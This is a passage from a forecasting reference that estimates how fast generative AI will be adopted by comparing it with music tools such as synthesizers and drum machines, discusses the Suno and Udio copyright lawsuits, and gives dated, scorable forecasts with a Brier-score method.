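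Bick and colleagues also find that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning it takes effort only once and makes further uses easier. The reason may instead be that keen people started earlier, but enthusiasm less easily explains why workers whose job tasks suit AI are also more likely to use it at home. If the learning explanation is right, the 45 percent who now use AI at work will keep finding uses for it even if few others start.

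Software developers are the best evidence that deep use can come soon after first use. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, many of them work with AI for half the day. Their work suits AI unusually well, because they can run a piece of code to see whether it works, and they often don't need anyone's permission. A nurse or an auditor can't test a judgment that way, so developers are a poor guide to how fast other occupations will follow.

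The PC may turn out to be the better reference class for hours, the measure closest to deep use. A logistic curve through the two shares of work hours assisted by generative AI, 4.1 and 6.3 percent, would reach half in about 2036, 14 years after ChatGPT's release. PCs took about 15 years to reach half of adults. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the curve rests on two points and the PC figure counts any use at all. Music's nearest equivalent is the digital audio workstation. Engineers edited hits on computers for years before Desmond Child made a number one without tape, and of the five tools, the workstation took the longest to reach half of its group once studios could afford it.

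## Adjusting for differences and writing dated forecasts

The five music tools took a median of six years to reach half of their groups after an affordable version went on sale. Generative AI differs from them in six main ways. Some change how many people use a tool, while others change only how much they make with it or whether anyone listens to the result. Each adjustment here therefore applies to a particular measure, because a single correction for "AI is faster" would be wrong for most questions. The adjustment sizes and the forecasts that use them are this reference's own estimates.

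### Price and delivery

Anyone with a phone can try an AI tool, usually for free. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* repeats an OpenAI employee's figure that the price of AI models fell by 99 percent in 18 months, a fall that took solar energy about 40 years. At that rate, the price halved every 2.7 months. Steep price cuts are not unique to AI, since the price of a digital keyboard halved about every seven months between Yamaha's GS1 and its DX7. Most AI users pay a flat fee or nothing, so they notice cheaper models mainly as better free versions.

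The six-year median already starts from the first affordable product, so a further correction for price would count price twice. Delivery over the internet does call for a correction. Goodwin and colleagues found stronger imitation among later electronics products, and allowing for this shortens the classic Bass curve's time to the halfway point by about 30 percent. The same cut would reduce the music tools' median from 6 years to 4.2, and the time to 10 percent from 2 years to 1.4.

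A logistic curve through those two adjusted points gives 36 percent for May 2026, close to the 39 percent of American workers who were using generative AI for work each week. But it gives only 12 percent for August 2024, when the true figure was 28 percent, so the adjustment makes growth too steep.

### Constant improvement

A DX7 from 1983 made the same sounds in 1986. Suno, by contrast, launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026 and retired all its older models the same day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). Users of a hosted tool get improvements without buying anything, but they can also lose a version they liked. Producers kept using the TR-808 for decades after Roland stopped making it.

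Better models have so far increased what AI can do more than the time people spend using it. Between August 2024 and May 2026, the time the average weekly user spent with AI at work rose by about 11 percent, or 6 percent a year. Even if better models caused the whole increase, the adjustment would be small. The effect looks much larger among software developers, since their use of agents nearly doubled in a year. For the whole workforce, a forecast could reasonably add 6 percent a year to hours per user for model improvement, with a wide margin above that, and add nothing to the share of people who use AI.

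### Whole works and whole jobs

Song generators can produce a whole song, whereas a musician using a synthesizer still had to write one. Professionals have been less keen on generating whole songs. In the Moises survey, about 47 percent of respondents had used AI to separate a recording into parts, but only 16 percent had generated a full song. A forecast of professional use based on tools like the synthesizer should therefore be lowered by about two-thirds if the question concerns whole songs.

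Listeners' objections have little to do with the sound. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that 97 percent of people in a 2025 blind test couldn't tell two AI songs from a real one. In the 2026 Ipsos survey that Wendel describes, 60 percent thought fully AI-generated tracks should stay out of the major charts, and 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter them out. Sixty-one percent would listen to one at least once out of curiosity, down five points from a year earlier.

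The difference between generating whole songs and working on parts of them may shrink. Suno now sells a browser-based workstation, Studio 2.0, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that users can change a single lyric or chorus by describing the edit. If song generators become editing tools, professionals' use of them could move much closer to their use of stem separation.

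Outside music, the comparable change is from software that helps with a task to an agent that finishes it. This could increase the amount of work AI does without changing the usual adoption figures. Bick, Blandin and Deming count the hours in which people use AI, so an agent that works overnight adds nothing to their total. If an employer then needs fewer staff, the people who leave also drop out of the survey's workforce, much as studio closures could raise the share of studios with workstations. There is no good reason to raise or lower the forecast of weekly users, but the forecast of assisted hours needs a higher upper limit.

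### The lawsuits against Suno and Udio

In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and its rival Udio through their trade body, the RIAA, accusing both of copying their recordings to train AI models. The AI companies' defence is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*, Suno conceded that its training used tens of millions of recordings, presumably including the plaintiffs'. In September 2026 it also admitted that it had taken audio from YouTube with a downloading program.

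The record companies have since taken different paths. The table gives their positions at the start of December 2026.

| Company | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | suing | settled in October 2025, with a licence |
| Warner | settled in November 2025, with a licence | settled in November 2025, with a licence |
| Sony | suing | suing |
| Others with licences | BMG, Believe | Merlin, Kobalt, Believe |

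Universal's and Sony's licence talks with Suno have reportedly stalled (Music Business Worldwide, *UMG and Sony seek to add 61000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*). The original case against Suno listed 560 recordings. After searching Suno's training data with audio-fingerprinting software, Universal and Sony asked to add 61,026 more. The judge refused in August 2026 but noted that they could file a separate suit (Complete Music Update, 2026). They did so on 18 September, over 60,202 recordings (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). Sony had already filed a second suit against Udio in July, over 30,117 recordings.

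At the American statutory rates of $750 to $150,000 per work, the second suit against Suno could cost it between $45 million and $9 billion. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in 2026, and damages for 36,000 recordings at the top rate would equal that valuation.

No ruling on fair use is likely before the second half of 2027. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) gives 22 June 2027 as the deadline for the motions that could settle the question without a trial. Suno wants the second suit to wait until then. Court dates often slip. In June 2026 the headline on Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) still described the ruling as near, and a later schedule had put the motions in April 2027. The Udio case is no quicker. Its judge has ordered the company to give Sony a sample of users' prompts and the resulting songs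 by 18 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The judge had already granted ten extensions on other matters. If any of that evidence becomes public, it could show more accurately than the surveys how people use a song generator.

Suno relies on two decisions about books, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges accepted AI training as fair use. In the Anthropic case, the judge stressed that the model's output did not resemble the books. The labels argue that generated songs compete directly with the recordings behind them, which is harder for Suno to answer. European courts don't apply fair use, and in July 2026 a Munich court found that Suno had infringed the rights of GEMA, the German songwriters' collecting society. Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026) reports that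 Suno must also disclose its revenue from the infringement. Similar societies in Denmark and Canada are suing too.

After two years of litigation, Suno has more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Suno trained v6 on licensed music and user data, without Universal's or Sony's recordings, so a ruling against the old models would not automatically remove the new ones. Large enough damages could still close the company. The lawsuits therefore justify a wider range for the number of people who generate songs, but no change to the estimate itself.

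### Settlements and sample clearance

Producers clear samples one record at a time and pay for each, whereas under the AI settlements the company that makes the tool pays for a whole catalogue. Suno shares part of its revenue with its licensors, who decide how to distribute it, and subscribers don't need further permission for each song they generate. The closest older case is probably the Korg M1, which came with sampled sounds that its owners could use freely.

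The labels have instead limited what users can take off the platforms. Under Warner's agreement, only paying subscribers can download songs from Suno, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that they face monthly caps. Udio doesn't let users take their songs off the platform at all, an arrangement the industry calls a walled garden. Universal favours this model, while Suno has resisted it. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio's licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* quotes Udio's chief executive defending it.

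After the *Grand Upright* ruling, hip-hop producers used 43 percent fewer samples per song, but almost none gave up sampling. The download limits should similarly reduce the number of AI-generated songs that reach streaming services more than the number of people who generate them. Suno's limits matter most, because Tidal traced 94 percent of its tagged AI tracks to Suno. But the AI share of deliveries to Tidal passed 60 percent on one day in November 2026, so the limits can't be very tight yet. Subtracting five percentage points from the forecast of AI's share of uploads seems fair, although the size of that adjustment isn't based on data.

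Suno's users also still have less complete permission than M1 owners. Under its terms, Suno gives paying subscribers its rights in the songs they make but doesn't promise that copyright exists in any of them. Under Warner Music Group's agreement with Suno, artists and songwriters must opt in before new AI songs can use their names, voices, likenesses or compositions.

As with older technologies, musicians are arguing over who gets the money. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal over the proceeds of the AI settlements. The same union stopped its members from recording in 1942 and won a royalty from the record companies. This time, the labels settled with the AI companies in 2025, before the union had comparable leverage over them.

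### Platforms that detect and exclude

Deezer can screen out AI songs, which no shop or radio station in the 1980s could do with records made with a drum machine. It had excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations by August 2026. According to Wendel, it also plans a switch that removes AI music from a user's search results. Deezer licenses its detector to other companies.

This difference hardly affects what musicians do at home. It mostly limits listening to AI tracks, which stayed at 1 to 3 percent of Deezer's streams while these tracks approached half of deliveries. But detection could weaken, because new generators may escape the detector and a band's re-recording of a generated song contains none of the traces it detects. The adjusted forecast is therefore for little growth in streams of *detected* AI songs, and it does not cover undetected ones.

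### A procedure for combining estimates

A forecaster can turn all this into a number in six steps:

1. Write down the group, the measure, the source that will settle the question and the date.
2. Take the estimate from the music base rates and apply the adjustments that bear on that measure. Call the result A.
3. Extend the current trend to the same date. Call this T.
4. Make an estimate from a rival class, such as the personal computer. Call this R.
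5. Combine them as forecast = ¼A + ½T + ¼R.
6. State a range that reflects how far the three estimates disagree.

The trend gets half the weight because the forecasts that Wagenvoort and colleagues tested were fairly accurate once a technology was well established. The exact weights are a judgment, and fixing them in advance prevents a forecaster from choosing weights that give the answer they want. If one of the three estimates is missing or irrelevant, its weight goes to the others.

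**Weekly use at work.** This forecast is for the share of employed American adults who will have used generative AI for work in the previous week, as measured by Bick, Blandin and Deming in August 2028. The music curve, with its median shortened to 4.2 years, gives A = 76 percent. Extending the growth between August 2024 and May 2026 gives T = 54 percent, with either a straight line or a logistic curve. R is based on personal computers, which went from 20 to 40 percent of adults in nine years, about 2.2 points a year. At that pace, weekly AI use would rise from 39 percent to 44 percent, so R = 44 percent.

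forecast = ¼ × 76 + ½ × 54 + ¼ × 44 = 57 percent

A and R differ by 32 points, so the range should be wide, and 45 to 68 percent is reasonable. Employers had to approve office computers, as many now have to approve AI, so the PC estimate partly reflects an obstacle that musicians rarely faced. Survey revisions could also matter, since Bick and colleagues raised their estimate for late 2024 by four points after publishing it.

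**Uploads to Deezer.** The question is what share of the tracks delivered to Deezer on an average day in December 2027 will be fully AI-generated. It has to specify an average because Deezer's figure of more than 50 percent is for peak days. On an ordinary day in October 2026, the share was probably about 49 percent.

There are no upload counts for the older tools, but drum machines show how fast a share can grow after passing the halfway point. The share of the biggest American hits that used them rose from 53 percent in 1986 to 73 percent in 1990, or five points a year. At that pace, AI's share of uploads to Deezer would reach 55 percent. That share has recently grown twice as fast, from 44 percent in April to about 49 percent in October, and would reach 61 percent if the trend continued. No other reference class has comparable data, so the forecast gives the recent trend two-thirds of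 the weight and drum machines one-third. The weighted average is 59 percent, or 54 percent after subtracting five points for download limits.

The range is 35 to 75 percent. Suno could tighten its limits, or one new generator with free downloads could offset their effect. Deezer's decision to delete unplayed and fraudulent tracks may also discourage some uploaders, though deleted tracks still count as deliveries.

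**Streams on Deezer.** Musicians who used synthesizers usually played them in songs that people had written and performed, so the music base rates get no weight in forecasting the share of streams that goes to fully generated songs. That share was 1 to 3 percent in both July and October 2026, and if it stays flat, it will be around 2 percent in December 2027.

But the number of AI songs available would keep growing. At 90,000 tracks a day, the 42 million that Deezer had detected by August 2026 would grow to about 86 million. If each track drew as many plays as now, AI's share of streams would roughly double to 4 percent. That is probably too high, because Deezer will delete tracks that nobody plays, and fraudulent plays by uploaders make up much of the present total. The central estimate is 3 percent, with a range of 1 to 6.

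Tidal and Bandcamp have both announced bans on fully AI-generated music. The question is whether either service will allow it again by the end of 2030. A service closing down would not count as a reversal.

The relevant reference class is restrictions that organisations could enforce, rather than tools. The American recording strike ended within four years, while the British limits on playing records, the embargo on library music and the licensing of samples all lasted longer. One of the four cases ended that soon, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of (1 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 33 percent. The recording strike ended when the companies agreed to pay, and Tidal could similarly decide to accept songs from licensed generators. There are also two services, and either could reverse its policy. However, Tidal loses little from the ban because almost nobody played the tracks, and most listeners want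 AI music labelled. These considerations roughly cancel out, so the forecast is 30 percent.

### Work hours and the LEAP panel

The best published forecasts for comparison come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18 percent of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10 percent. The median expert also saw a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 9 percent.

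Murphy and colleagues date the starting level of 4.1 percent to November 2024, three months later than the FRED Blog does. Using their date, a straight line through that figure and the 6.3 percent for May 2026 reaches about 13 percent at the end of 2030, and a logistic curve reaches about 21 percent. The median expert's forecast of 18 percent lies between the two, partly by luck. Respondents saw an out-of-date baseline of 2 percent, so a forecast of 18 percent implied a ninefold increase, whereas reaching it from the revised baseline takes a little more than a fourfold increase.

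The forecast is easier to judge when the hours are split into the share of workers who use AI and the time each user spends with it. If two-thirds of workers use AI weekly by the end of 2030, and the time each spends with it keeps growing by 6 percent a year, AI use would cover about 14 percent of all work hours. Reaching 18 percent would require the average user to spend nearly 11 hours of a 40-hour week with AI, up from a little over six. Many programmers already spend more than that, but workers in most occupations spend far less.

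The 14 percent figure assumes that the time each user spends with AI keeps growing slowly. Agents that can handle harder work could make that time grow faster, so the forecast here is 17 percent, with a range of 10 to 35.

That is close to the LEAP median, though the two forecasts share some data. A median alone doesn't show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each expert is. Murphy and colleagues found that each of these accounted for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts.

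### The forecasts and how to score them

The table gives the five forecasts in a checkable form. The ranges are meant to contain the outcome 80 percent of the time.

| Question | Central estimate and range | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully AI share of tracks delivered to Deezer, daily average, December 2027 | 54% (35–75%) | above 50% | 60% |
| Fully AI share of Deezer's streams, December 2027 | 3% (1–6%) | above 5% | 15% |
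| Employed American adults who used generative AI for work in the previous week, August 2028 | 57% (45–68%) | at least 50% | 75% |
| Tidal or Bandcamp admits fully AI-generated music again by the end of 2030 | – | it happens | 30% |
| American work hours in which people use generative AI, end of 2030 | 17% (10–35%) | at least 18% | 45% |

If Deezer gives a range for streams, as it does now, the second event counts as having happened only if the whole range is above 5 percent. If Deezer publishes no figure for December 2027, the nearest month with a published figure counts instead.

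The Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, is lowest on average for forecasters who state what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the stated forecast p, and it is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes that a ban has a 30 percent chance of reversal but forecasts 0 would expect a score of 0.30, instead of the 0.21 they would expect from forecasting 30 percent.

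As an example, suppose that the Deezer uploads and weekly use at work pass their thresholds and the other three events don't happen. The score is

B = (0.40² + 0.15² + 0.25² + 0.30² + 0.45²) / 5 = 0.11

If weekly use instead falls just short of half, the third term rises from 0.25² to 0.75², and this one outcome nearly doubles the score to 0.21.

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities would give an expected score of 0.20 on these five questions, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50 percent. Luck can easily outweigh a difference that small. The better forecaster would need about 55 independent questions of this kind to be ahead by two standard errors, the usual rough test of whether a gap is more than chance. A forecaster who wants a meaningful record would need to ask about many occupations, services and countries, and choose questions that don't all depend on the same event.
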